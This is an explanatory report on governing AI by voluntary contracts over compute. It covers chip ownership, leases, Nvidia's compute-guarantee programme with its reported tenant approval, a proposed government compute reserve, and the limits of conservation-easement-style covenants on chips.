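# Voluntary contracts by which owners limit access to or control over compute

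## Who owns compute and what an owner can sign away

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it consists of specialised chips in data centres. The firms that own these chips can sell them, lease them, agree to bar certain users or uses, or accept payment to leave them idle. Because these contracts are voluntary, they can be used to govern AI without a new law. Their reach depends on who holds the chips and which of the holder's powers a contract can transfer.

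### Chips, clusters and clouds

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training a model and in running it afterwards (called "inference"). Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best-known kind. A cluster is a set of chips connected fast enough that thousands of them can work on a single job. A cloud provider owns or leases clusters and rents customers access to them.

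Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, gave four reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a holder can give them to one party and withhold them from another. Anyone with a chip's specifications can quantify what it can do. Very few companies can design the chips, make them or build the machines that make them. They also note that this control weakens over time, because better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. Some capable systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A contract over compute therefore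 gives the most control over the largest general models and hardly any over small specialised ones.

Ownership is concentrated too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s based on its peak speed on low-precision arithmetic. This measure is rough because real performance varies with the job, and the data miss some owners.

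Cost explains much of the concentration. A single large site can cost more than $30 billion, and a firm that spends that much needs enough work to keep the site in use. These five firms have enough, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses among them: renting chips out through the cloud, supplying in-house AI laboratories, and running products such as search and advertising systems. Meta has no cloud business and Oracle is mostly a cloud business, but each can keep a very large number of chips in use.

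The best-known AI developers mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, and found that both companies own very little of the hardware they use. The main exception among independent developers was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned most of its compute before SpaceX acquired the company. Someone who wants to limit a frontier developer by contract can therefore seek an agreement with either the developer or the handful of firms that rent compute to it.

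### The layers of control over one data centre

One company rarely owns all of a data centre. At the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI expects to have its largest cluster, the land is on a ground lease from Lancium, a developer that also provides the power infrastructure, as Bisnow reported. A venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the buildings. Crusoe designs, develops and operates the first two, and Oracle has taken the whole complex on a long lease, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Obtains $2.3B for Data Center Project*. J.P. Morgan supplied the $2.3 billion, and four months later it led a group that lent another $7.1 billion for the second phase, as reported in Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

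Nvidia makes the chips at Stargate Abilene, Oracle owns them, and OpenAI has the right to use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the full site will have about 1.02 million H100-equivalents of compute and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Those figures are based on its estimate that the last two of the site's eight buildings will start operating around the beginning of November 2026.

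| Layer | At Abilene | How it could shut a user out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Refuse to sell more chips; it has no general say over chips already sold |
| Landlord | Lancium for the land; the Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary venture for the buildings | End the lease if the tenant breaks it, which removes Oracle and everyone Oracle serves |
| Lender | J.P. Morgan and the banks with it | Take over the security after a default |
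| Chip owner | Oracle | Decline to lease, or take the chips back when the lease allows |
| Cloud operator | Oracle | Disable one customer's account and leave the others running |
| Tenant of the compute | OpenAI | Refuse its own customers access to the models it runs there |

Only the cloud operator can quickly shut out a single user without disturbing anyone else. In 2025, Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from its vice chair, Brad Smith. The Guardian had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians, a use that Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid.

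A landlord or a lender has a blunter power, but can normally use it only if its own counterparty defaults. Crusoe's staff could presumably cut the electricity to a building they operate, but being able to do so is no defence to a claim for breach of the lease. Nvidia's power lies mainly in deciding whether to fill a customer's next order. Some proposals would change that by building controls into the hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a white paper that argues for a way to halt large training runs worldwide, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list chips with built-in limits on calculation and chips that need a licence to keep working. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

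At Abilene, one company fills two of the rows. Elsewhere, the owner and operator are different firms. Microsoft, for instance, rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and sublets it to its own customers. Microsoft's promises about those chips can last only as long as its right to them.

### The rights that come with ownership

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights. A chip's owner may use it, keep others from using it, lease it, sell it, alter it, destroy it, or leave it idle. The owner can transfer one of these rights by contract and keep the others.

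SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is a lease of this kind. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic the use of Colossus 1, a cluster of roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs that Musk's company had built to train its own model, Grok. SpaceX still owns the hardware and can regain its use, because either party can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the securities filing described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A loan secured on chips divides the rights differently. The borrower keeps using the chips, while the lender gains a claim that takes effect on default and usually bars the borrower from selling them in the meantime.

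An owner can sign away only the rights it still has. Oracle owns the Abilene chips but has already committed their use to OpenAI, so it could not accept money to leave them idle without breaking that commitment, unless OpenAI signed as well. The same holds wherever a cloud company has rented out its fleet, so a programme aimed at owners would often need tenants' signatures too. It would also have to find out who the owners are. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, without strict legal criteria, and notes that outside investors or developers part-own some sites, including some of xAI's. The 71% is a fair guide to who controls compute, but it doesn't show who could validly sign.

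### Contract, pledge, licence condition and statute

Here, a voluntary contract is an agreement between parties who were each free to refuse, in which each gives something and can hold the other to its promise. Three other instruments can impose the same limit on a chip owner. A pledge is a firm's statement of what it will or will not do, made without an agreement with anyone else. A licence condition is a term that a government attaches to a permission the firm needs, such as a permit to export advanced chips. The firm may decline the permit, but then it cannot lawfully export the chips. A licence between two companies, such as one to use a patent, is an ordinary contract. A statute binds the firm whether or not it agrees. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

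A pledge and a contract can use identical words, but they differ in who can release the firm from its commitment. If a developer's board resolves to train no model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes the resolution, the board can later repeal it. A regulator might object if the firm had misled customers or investors, but ordinarily nobody can compel the firm to keep to its policy. If the developer instead agrees to the same limit in a contract with a customer, who gives something in return, it must get the customer's release before exceeding the limit or answer for a breach.

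Microsoft once made a promise similar to the second developer's to OpenAI, which was also its cloud customer. Their partnership barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that performs at human level) on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI group, told the magazine that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of that scale. To lift these limits, Microsoft had to renegotiate with OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. Compute thresholds remained only for models that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI was declared, and they were well above the size of the leading systems of the day. The parties amended the deal again in April 2026. Microsoft's list of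 the main terms included no compute threshold, and The Decoder reported that the AGI clause had been removed.

The cap on model size held Microsoft to a limit that its own AI chief resented, which a pledge could not have done. But it loosened as soon as OpenAI agreed to the change. Nobody outside the two companies had a say, although outsiders might have cared a good deal about how large a model Microsoft trained.

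Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" it leases to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Anthropic has not agreed to the right if it appears only in Musk's post. If it is in the contract, SpaceX can enforce it, though harm to humanity would be difficult to prove in court. The question is less pressing in practice because SpaceX can also end the lease for lesser reasons by giving 90 days' notice.

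### Limiting who, what for, and how much

Contracts that restrict compute can aim at different things, and a contract that achieves one aim may do nothing for the others.

Some contracts limit who uses the chips. Musk wrote, in posts quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that SpaceX will supply AI companies that are taking the right steps to ensure their AI is good for humanity. To apply a rule like this, a supplier needs to do little more than check the customer's identity and conduct before signing. The rule's weakness is that a refused customer may rent from someone else, and the chips it would have used go to another tenant.

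Limits on what chips are used for are harder to enforce. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli unit, its privacy commitments barred it from opening the customer's files. It relied on billing and other business records, and Smith credited The Guardian with sources that Microsoft could not have reached. According to Heim and colleagues, data centre operators know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through. Inference for the public needs constant traffic, whereas training mostly uses data stored on site. A promise not to train large models is therefore easier to check than a promise not to conduct surveillance, because surveillance may look like any other storage.

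Limits on total compute use are the rarest kind, and a cap on the size of each model is easily mistaken for one. The Microsoft cap restricted the size of each model but let the company train any number of smaller ones. FLOP counts the operations in a whole training run, while FLOPS measures operations per second. Fortune described the Microsoft cap in FLOPS but also as a rough gauge of cumulative computing power, and the same ambiguity in a contract would invite a dispute. Abilene's peak speed is about 2 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second. If it could sustain that speed, which no real cluster does, it would perform 10^26 operations in about fourteen hours. Its user could respect a cap of 10^26 operations per model and still start a new model of that size almost every day. To limit total compute, a contract has to limit the number of chips or the hours they run.

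### Three families of contract

Owners and their counterparties can pursue these aims through three types of contract. In the first, someone gains control of chips by buying them, leasing them or committing to buy them, and then decides who uses them. Examples include Nvidia's partnership contracts with AI developers and the proposed compute reserve, a body that would buy chips and control their release to users.

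Under a restriction on use, the owner keeps the chips but promises not to allow certain users or purposes. The closest parallel outside computing is the conservation easement, in which a landowner keeps the land but gives a land trust or government the right to block certain uses of it.

In a payment for non-use, the owner keeps the chips and accepts money to run them less or leave them idle. The buyer receives no computing.

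## Gaining control by purchase, lease or purchase commitment

A party that wants control over AI chips can buy them, lease them exclusively, reserve time on them from a cloud provider, or promise to pay for a set amount of computing, used or not. These arrangements differ in how much control they transfer and in who loses money when the chips sit idle.

### Four forms of contract

An outright sale transfers all of the owner's rights over the chips to the buyer. The buyer can run them, rent them out, resell them or leave them unused, and it bears the whole loss if nobody uses them. The seller may still have some duties, such as repairs under warranty. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs to its data centres over about two years, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Once AWS owns them, it decides who uses them.

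An exclusive lease gives a tenant the right to use particular chips for a set time and to keep everyone else, including the owner, from using them. The owner keeps title to the chips and whatever value they have when the lease ends. During the lease, the tenant pays for the chips even when they are idle. Afterwards, the owner has to find another tenant. The lease at SpaceX's Colossus 1 could end on 90 days' notice.

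A capacity reservation is a cloud provider's promise to keep a certain amount of compute available to a customer for a set period. The customer normally has no right to any particular chip. The provider runs the machines, replaces broken ones and, if the contract allows it, rents out hours the customer does not use.

In a take-or-pay commitment, by contrast, the buyer makes the promise, agreeing to pay for a set amount even if it uses less. Suppose a company commits to 1,000 chips for a year at $4 per chip per hour. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives roughly that price for a recent Nvidia chip on a six-year fixed contract. The company owes about $35 million however much it uses the chips. If it runs them only 60% of the time, it pays $6.67 per chip for each hour of use.

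| Form | What the buyer controls | What the owner keeps | Who pays for idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Everything, including resale | Nothing, since the buyer is now the owner | Buyer |
| Exclusive lease | The use of specific chips until the lease ends | Title, and the use of the chips afterwards | Tenant during the lease, owner after it |
| Reservation of capacity | A set amount of computing, on chips the provider picks | Title, operation and sometimes the unused hours | Owner, unless the customer must pay regardless |
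| Take-or-pay commitment | Only what other clauses grant | Whatever other clauses do not give away | Buyer, up to the amount it committed to |

A take-or-pay clause alone transfers risk but not control, though in practice it nearly always comes with a lease or a reservation. Nishball and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has an interest in this business's growth because it sells market data and advice to the business's lenders. They report that the most common large rental is a five-year take-or-pay contract backed by one of the biggest cloud companies. Lenders insist on such contracts because they make the loan that paid for the chips only as risky as the customer. The few providers that still offer one-year rentals sometimes demand full payment in advance, and some collect enough this way to pay for the whole cluster.

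This arrangement also determines who gets compute. A company with a strong credit rating can reserve a cluster for five years, while a start-up with cash but no rating has to take fewer chips than it wants, or wait. Nvidia set out to change this in July 2026, and in doing so gained some control over chips it had already sold.

### How Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership works

The programme, which Nvidia announced on 1 July, addressed a financing problem. A small cloud firm has to spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings before it has many customers, but lenders won't advance the money until it has a customer they trust.

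The cloud firm buys its chips from Nvidia and rents them to whomever it can find. Nvidia promises to rent part of the site's capacity if nobody else will, at a price per chip-hour that the two companies agree on for each year of the contract, which typically lasts six years. This guarantees the firm a minimum revenue. A bank sizes its loan as if Nvidia were the only tenant. According to Nishball and colleagues, banks want income in that case to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, which usually allows them to lend 70 to 80% of the value of the hardware.

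The cloud firm keeps all the rent up to the guaranteed price and shares any rent above it with Nvidia. Nishball and colleagues illustrate this with a chip that rents for $6.75 an hour in the first year against a guarantee of $3.68. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it receives $1.23 of the $3.07 excess, leaving the cloud firm with $5.52 in total. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint as *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*, put Nvidia's share at 50% in the proposed deals, which would leave the cloud firm with about $5.22 on the same rent.

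Under its revenue-sharing model, Nvidia makes no loan and gives no credit on the chips. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) is misleading about where the money comes from when it describes the clouds as giving up a share of revenue in place of paying the full cost upfront.

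Nvidia and the cloud firm's shareholders bear the risk of idle chips, while the lender is protected. Nvidia has to pay if the capacity it guaranteed finds no tenant, and the shareholders lose their profit because the guaranteed price is low. In the SemiAnalysis model, a firm that rents to other customers by the year earns an annual return of about 25%, while a firm that has to fall back on Nvidia earns nothing or loses a little. A firm with the same customers and no guarantee earns nearly 41% in the model, but most small firms could not have borrowed the money without the guarantee.

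Nvidia reported $36 billion in commitments under these agreements in its filing for the quarter that ended in July. The sum falls as cloud firms sell capacity to other customers. The first two partners were Sharon AI, which plans up to 40,000 chips in Australia under a six-year agreement, and Firmus, whose campus at Batam in Indonesia could grow to 170,000 chips. Nvidia had made a similar agreement a year earlier with CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist AI clouds. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Slips After-Hours On Report Nvidia Hit Pause*, Nvidia agreed to buy the company's leftover capacity through 2032 in a deal first valued at $6.3 billion.

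### Who picks the tenants

The guarantee itself does not require Nvidia to have a view on who rents the chips. Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that the cloud firm was "of course free to rent to any other customer". But at the end of August, the Journal's sources said that Nvidia had told some cloud firms they could rent only to customers it approved. They also said that Nvidia preferred to spread the capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of one large one. Some of the firms objected that they should be able to choose their own customers.

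The two accounts may describe different stages of the talks, or different firms, since each cloud negotiates its own terms. The accounts may also differ on what counts as freedom. Nishball and colleagues themselves say that renting everything to one customer for six years would go against the spirit of the programme.

Nvidia's biggest customers, the large cloud companies, also design their own AI chips. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) lists reducing Nvidia's dependence on those customers among the programme's purposes. A guarantee that helped a small cloud firm rent its whole site to one of those companies would defeat that purpose.

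According to the Journal, Nvidia had stepped back from some of the deals the week before, less than two months after it launched the programme. The newspaper could not establish why, but reported that some Nvidia employees had told current and potential customers that the programme might attract antitrust scrutiny, and that there were sensitivities about how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business. The worry is understandable because a company that sells most of an essential input and also approves its buyers' customers can influence competition in a market where it does not sell. Kress had told investors a day earlier that Nvidia was a "neutral partner" to every cloud firm.

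Nvidia denied pausing the programme. Its spokeswoman said that the model was still operating and that Nvidia was adapting it because demand was high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* pointed out that the Journal had reported only that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, not that it had abandoned the programme. Both statements can therefore be true. The spokeswoman did not address the matter of approved customers.

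The programme continued after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned. By November, Kress was running the company in the interim. Nvidia reported $32 billion of agreements with specialist AI clouds, down from $36 billion. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) explained that these agreements depend on the firms finding finance and getting their equipment running. The drop could mean that cloud firms had signed up other customers, as the programme intends, or that some deals had fallen away. Kress said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" as other sources of capital appeared, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* quoted her promise to be selective in its support. Observer's report does not mention customer approval, so it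 is unclear whether any signed agreement gives Nvidia a veto over tenants.

Rising rents have meanwhile made the guarantee less valuable to the cloud firms that hold it. Kress said in November that rents for one recent Nvidia chip, the Blackwell Ultra B300, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. When rents are that high, a cloud firm is unlikely to need its guaranteed price, and it gives up more to Nvidia every month. A firm that can borrow without the guarantee would do better to refuse it, along with any conditions on its tenants.

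Nvidia's attempted veto matters for AI governance because it would have let the company screen the users of chips it did not own, in return for a guarantee that it expected never to have to honour. A government or foundation could in principle offer the same bargain to exclude different customers, such as developers that refuse safety testing. It would need good credit but little cash at the start. It would influence only owners who need help to borrow, and the five companies that own most of the world's compute do not. That influence would also shrink if, as the programme's backers hope, lenders eventually finance small clouds without a guarantee.

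### The compute reserve

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a "compute reserve", run by one or more governments, that would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips as leading manufacturers produce them. The reserve is presented as one illustration of how governments might change the pace of AI progress, and the nineteen co-authors disagree about which of the paper's ideas would be desirable.

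The argument for the reserve starts with a simpler policy, a legal quota on how many AI chips makers may produce each year. A quota would raise prices and hurt the buyers who already struggle to afford compute. It would probably cut chipmakers' profits, which would turn powerful firms against it, and discourage them from building factories that a government might later want. It also wouldn't let the government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

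A reserve would avoid most of this by paying for the chips. The government would buy at fair market value, so chipmakers would keep earning and still have reason to expand. It could then resell the chips or rent out time on them, and refuse large quantities to unvetted buyers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that it might review the evidence on risk every six months. In their example, the reserve concludes that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt. It fills only half of each order from the previous six months, then buys the other half itself and holds it for at least another six months. The reserve might also publish safety measures that developers would have to meet before the next release.

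The operator could recover part of the cost by renting out chips in the reserve for work that does little to advance frontier AI, such as graphics rendering. It would have to monitor how tenants used the chips, and some kinds of use are hard to tell apart from outside.

Chipmakers would join because they would get the same price as they would without the reserve, and buyers would join because the reserve would be the main or only source of advanced chips. A developer could turn down the reserve's terms only by going without new chips. In one version, the sellers' participation may not be voluntary either. Sastry and colleagues mention the US Defense Production Act, which lets the government place orders that a supplier must fill ahead of all others. A chipmaker would receive the full price for such an order but could not refuse it.

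The paper lists several drawbacks of a reserve. It would slow the growth of compute, but total compute would still rise and better algorithms would continue to make each chip more useful. Existing owners would keep what they have, so a reserve would not control the fleets that the five largest owners already hold. It would also add to the demand for chips and so probably raise their price, although a buyer that large might be able to bargain. It would concentrate power in the member states or even in the individual officials who ran it. And it would need a great deal of public money in advance to buy assets that lose value as better chips appear.

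Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion, including networking equipment as well as chips, for the three months to 25 October 2026. At that rate, a reserve that held back half of six months' output would tie up about $108 billion in Nvidia's products alone. The market was far smaller when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, and the cost has become a more serious obstacle since.

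The loss of value now looks less certain. Customers who renewed multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Kress. In a shortage, old chips can rent for more than they did when new, and a reserve that held back supply would help create one. But an operator could not count on higher rents, because releasing the chips would bring them down again. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz also told Observer that nobody knows how long the present pricing power will last.

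Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve to a central bank, which controls the supply of money, and to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Nishball and colleagues call Nvidia the "Central Bank of AI". In both cases a powerful institution stands ready to buy compute, but Nvidia promises to buy it to bring more onto the market, while the reserve would buy it to hold some back.

### Buying to use, and buying to keep others out

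Nvidia also buys compute for its own use. In November it had $102 billion of commitments to cloud services and data-centre leases, to design and test chips and to develop its own models. It also had the $32 billion of agreements with small clouds. These too can oblige Nvidia to pay for computing time, but it hopes others will take the capacity.

A buyer can also leave others short without intending to. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reported that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because it ordered memory chips several years ahead. Nvidia needs the memory to build its products, but memory was already scarce, and chips promised to Nvidia can't go to other customers.

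Other terms deliberately exclude competitors. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee leases, with a maximum exposure of $105 billion, at a data-centre campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant for 20 years. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's hardware, with some exceptions. OpenAI still gets its compute, but rival chipmakers are largely prevented from supplying the site.

Suppose two buyers sign identical contracts, each an exclusive five-year lease of 10,000 chips at $4 per chip-hour, or about $1.75 billion. One is a start-up that wants to train models. The other is a foundation that thinks AI is moving too fast and wants to keep the chips away from developers. On the first day, both leases have the same effect on everyone else, because each takes 10,000 chips off the market. The owner receives the same rent either way and may not care which buyer it signed with.

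The start-up stops leasing when it has enough chips to train its models. The foundation has no such stopping point, because a developer that cannot rent the chips it holds will look for others, and makers keep producing more. The foundation can affect the total compute available to developers only by taking up a large share of the supply and continuing to do so.

The start-up and the foundation will also respond differently to a rise in price. If chips like theirs rent for $6.75 an hour on short contracts and the lease allows subletting, the start-up might sublet whatever it doesn't need. Subletting would defeat the foundation's purpose, so it has to turn down as much as $240 million in the first year alone. The pressure on it to sublet will grow as compute becomes scarcer, which is also when its restraint matters most.

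Competition law might treat them differently too. A competition authority might well ask why a dominant firm had leased capacity and left it unused, whereas a court enforcing the lease would not ordinarily ask about the tenant's reasons. A small foundation is less likely than a company like Nvidia to face such scrutiny from a competition authority.

The most practical difference between the two buyers is the terms they need. The start-up's lawyers will press for a firm start date, fast connections between chips and quick repairs. The foundation needs none of these, since its purpose would be met even if the chips never worked. But under an ordinary lease, the owner could spend the rent on another 10,000 chips and offer them to the developers that the foundation meant to exclude. To prevent that, the foundation would need a promise about the owner's other chips and future purchases, which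 a lease of particular machines doesn't contain.

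## Restricting how chips are used, or paying for them to stand idle

A foundation can pay a chip owner for a promise about how it will use its chips, while the owner keeps them. American landowners have made similar deals with conservation groups for decades, and the law has a special instrument for them, the conservation easement. Nobody appears to have published a detailed equivalent for AI chips, so applying the idea to compute rests on analogy.

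### How a conservation easement works

Suppose a farmer at the edge of a growing town signs a deed, called a conservation easement, that gives a land trust (a charity that protects land) the right to stop anyone from building houses on her farm. She may do it for cash, for a tax deduction or because she loves the place. She still owns the farm and can work it, lease it or sell it. The land trust, known as the "holder" of the easement, gains no right to occupy the land. Smith, Allden and Appel explain in *Legal Aspects of Conservation Easements* that the owner gives up certain uses and the duty to protect the land passes to the holder.

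Under the old common law, this deed would probably have failed. According to *Enforcing Conservation Easements* (McLaughlin, 2022), judges recognised only four easements that let one person veto another's use of land, which protected light, air, artificial streams and the physical support of land or buildings. Judges particularly disliked restrictions whose holder owned no neighbouring land that benefited. All fifty states and the District of Columbia have since passed statutes that remove these obstacles for conservation easements. To qualify, the easement must serve a purpose that benefits the public, and its holder must generally be a government body or a charity.

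The parties then record the deed in the county's land records, where a later buyer's lawyer will find it. An easement does not override rights that others already have in the land, so a bank with a mortgage keeps its full claim unless it consents. A careful easement holder therefore gets the bank's signature first.

After that, the holder inspects the land, commonly once a year and often with volunteers. Pessar writes in *Organic Conservation Easements on Working Agricultural Lands* that these visits are often superficial. If an inspector finds the foundations of a new house, the holder asks the owner to remove them and can sue if the owner refuses. The restriction still applies if the owner received nothing for it and bought the farm thirty years after the farmer signed. Money is the usual limit on enforcement. Pessar cites a survey in which 26 of the 97 land trusts that had faced a violation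 or a legal challenge would have considered legal action at least once with more funding.

Some deeds, such as the American Farmland Trust's model *Deed of Agricultural Conservation Easement*, go further than a ban and require the owner to keep farming. If the land goes unused for two years in a row, the easement holder gives notice. Six months later, the holder may lease the land for two to five years, sublet it to a farmer and pay the owner half of the rent left after expenses.

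An easement can end in a few ways. Some run for a fixed number of years, although a US tax deduction generally requires a permanent one. A court can end an easement whose purpose has become impossible to achieve, and a government can take the land for public use and pay compensation. State law determines whether the owner and the holder can end it by agreement. The uniform act that about half the states follow lets them release it as they would any other easement. An easement may also lapse if the holder comes to own the land. Alabama's highest court applied that rule in 2022, holding that an entity could not hold a conservation easement on its own property.

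The Land Trust Alliance (2025) describes the easement as a "voluntary and legally binding agreement". WeConservePA's guide for land trusts, *A Conservation Easement Is Not a Voluntary Agreement*, argues that this description is misleading. The first owner chooses to sign, but the easement is a property right to block certain uses, so it then binds her and every later owner. The difference matters for chips because an ordinary contract binds only the people who signed it.

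### What carries over to chips

The first signature has an easy equivalent for chips. A cloud company can promise a foundation not to rent chips for certain work, and the foundation can sue if the company breaks the promise. The rule about existing rights also applies, so a tenant such as OpenAI at Abilene would have to sign, and probably the lenders too.

Ships, cars and land have registers of title, but AI chips have none, so a buyer of used chips has no public record to check for promises an earlier owner made. The conservation statutes do not help either, because they cover land, for purposes such as protecting farmland, habitats and historic places.

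Chips are also harder to inspect than houses or farms, which stay in place and can be seen from the road. Chips can be moved to another building or country, and a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one training a permitted model. An inspector would need a list of serial numbers to know that the right machines were still there, and the operator's job records to know what they had been doing.

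The biggest difference between chips and land is how long they last. Nvidia's guarantees to cloud firms typically run for six years, whereas a field lasts indefinitely. A permanent restriction on a chip would end when nobody wanted to run the chip any more, and the owner could escape it sooner by replacing the restricted chips. A useful contract therefore has to cover replacements or apply to the owner's whole business.

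Chips' short life also means that one defence of easements doesn't apply to them. *Trading Green* (Helm, Parker and Shost 2026) notes that easements cover 38 million acres in the United States and are mostly funded through tax breaks. Critics complain that this money often goes to owners who would never have built anything. Pessar replies that a permanent restriction will outlast present conditions, and an owner may well want to build at some point. With a five-year restriction on a chip, the payer gets nothing for its money unless the owner would probably have done the forbidden thing within those five years.

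### Why a covenant on a chip rarely binds its next owner

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a cloud firm that promises never to use them for military work or resell them to a buyer who would. If the firm then sells them to a defence contractor, Nvidia can sue the firm, but its position against the contractor, which promised nothing, is much weaker.

American courts have held to this rule for more than a century. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) traces it through *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman*, a 1907 federal appeal. A medicine maker sold to druggists who agreed to resale restrictions, including price controls. A discount reseller who knew about the agreement bought from a druggist anyway. The court refused to enforce the terms against the reseller, saying that a covenant that could bind later owners of land "will not run with or attach itself to a mere chattel" (a movable good).

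Patent law offers no way round the rule, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. It fitted these cartridges with a microchip that blocked reuse. Other companies collected the empties, got round the microchip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so it sued them for patent infringement. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, even if the buyer had agreed to restrictions. The Court applied the same rule to cartridges sold abroad, though Justice Ginsburg dissented on that point.

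Lexmark could still enforce its contracts against its own customers, and Nvidia could enforce its contract against the cloud firm. That contract can also require the cloud firm to sell only to buyers who sign the same terms, which binds each later buyer until somebody sells without getting a signature. Nvidia might then sue the defence contractor for interfering with a contract, if it could show that the contractor knew about the promise and deliberately brought about the breach. D'Onfro notes that the likely remedy is money, whereas the party that wrote the restriction usually wants a court order to stop the use.

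There are exceptions, but a chip owner would be unwise to count on them. In 1959 a Californian court held a later buyer of damaged tins of fruit salad to an earlier buyer's promise to repackage them, largely to protect Kraft's brand. *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products* (2024), an article for licensing specialists, finds some later legal authority for binding buyers of goods, but says most of it relies on a simple analogy with land.

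Terms of this kind have also been returning through contract law. Tamko, which makes roofing shingles, prints a contract on the wrapping that is meant to bind the building's owner. It keeps winning in court, in one case because the judges treated the roofer who opened the package as the homeowner's agent. That reasoning would hardly apply to the defence contractor, because the cloud firm bought its chips for itself and not as the contractor's agent.

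Scholars disagree about whether to keep the old rule. D'Onfro wants courts to enforce it strictly, because hidden conditions raise the cost of buying anything, can lead to waste and leave control of goods with a few sellers. Klerman and Bechtold's *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* argues that buyers can now get notice of restrictions through registries and electronic tags, and that renewal fees would end restrictions nobody values. Donald Kochan's sympathetic review for Jotwell adds that sellers have a reason to limit the conditions they impose, since a condition usually lowers the price they can get.

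Klerman and Bechtold's argument fits AI chips better than it fits shingles, because companies with lawyers buy chips by the thousand and one database could list every chip in a large cluster. But D'Onfro's worry about control also applies more strongly to AI chips, because Nvidia sells most of them. A legal power to attach lasting conditions to chips would belong to Nvidia first, and a foundation would have to bargain for a share of it.

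### Substitutes for a covenant

A restriction on a chip rarely binds whoever buys it next, so the simplest alternative is to lease the chip instead of selling it. The owner can write use limits into the lease, and these also bind any subtenant, because a tenant can pass on only the rights it has. Courts also accept limits on transfer more readily when they apply to a tenant than to an outright owner. But leasing ties up the owner's money. If Nvidia leased its chips instead of selling them, it would wait years for much of its income.

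An outside body, such as a foundation, can use the same method through a sale and leaseback. The foundation would buy a cluster, lease it back to the seller and put the restrictions in the lease. Companies often raise money through leasebacks, so the arrangement is familiar, but the foundation would have to pay the full price of the chips to control only part of their use.

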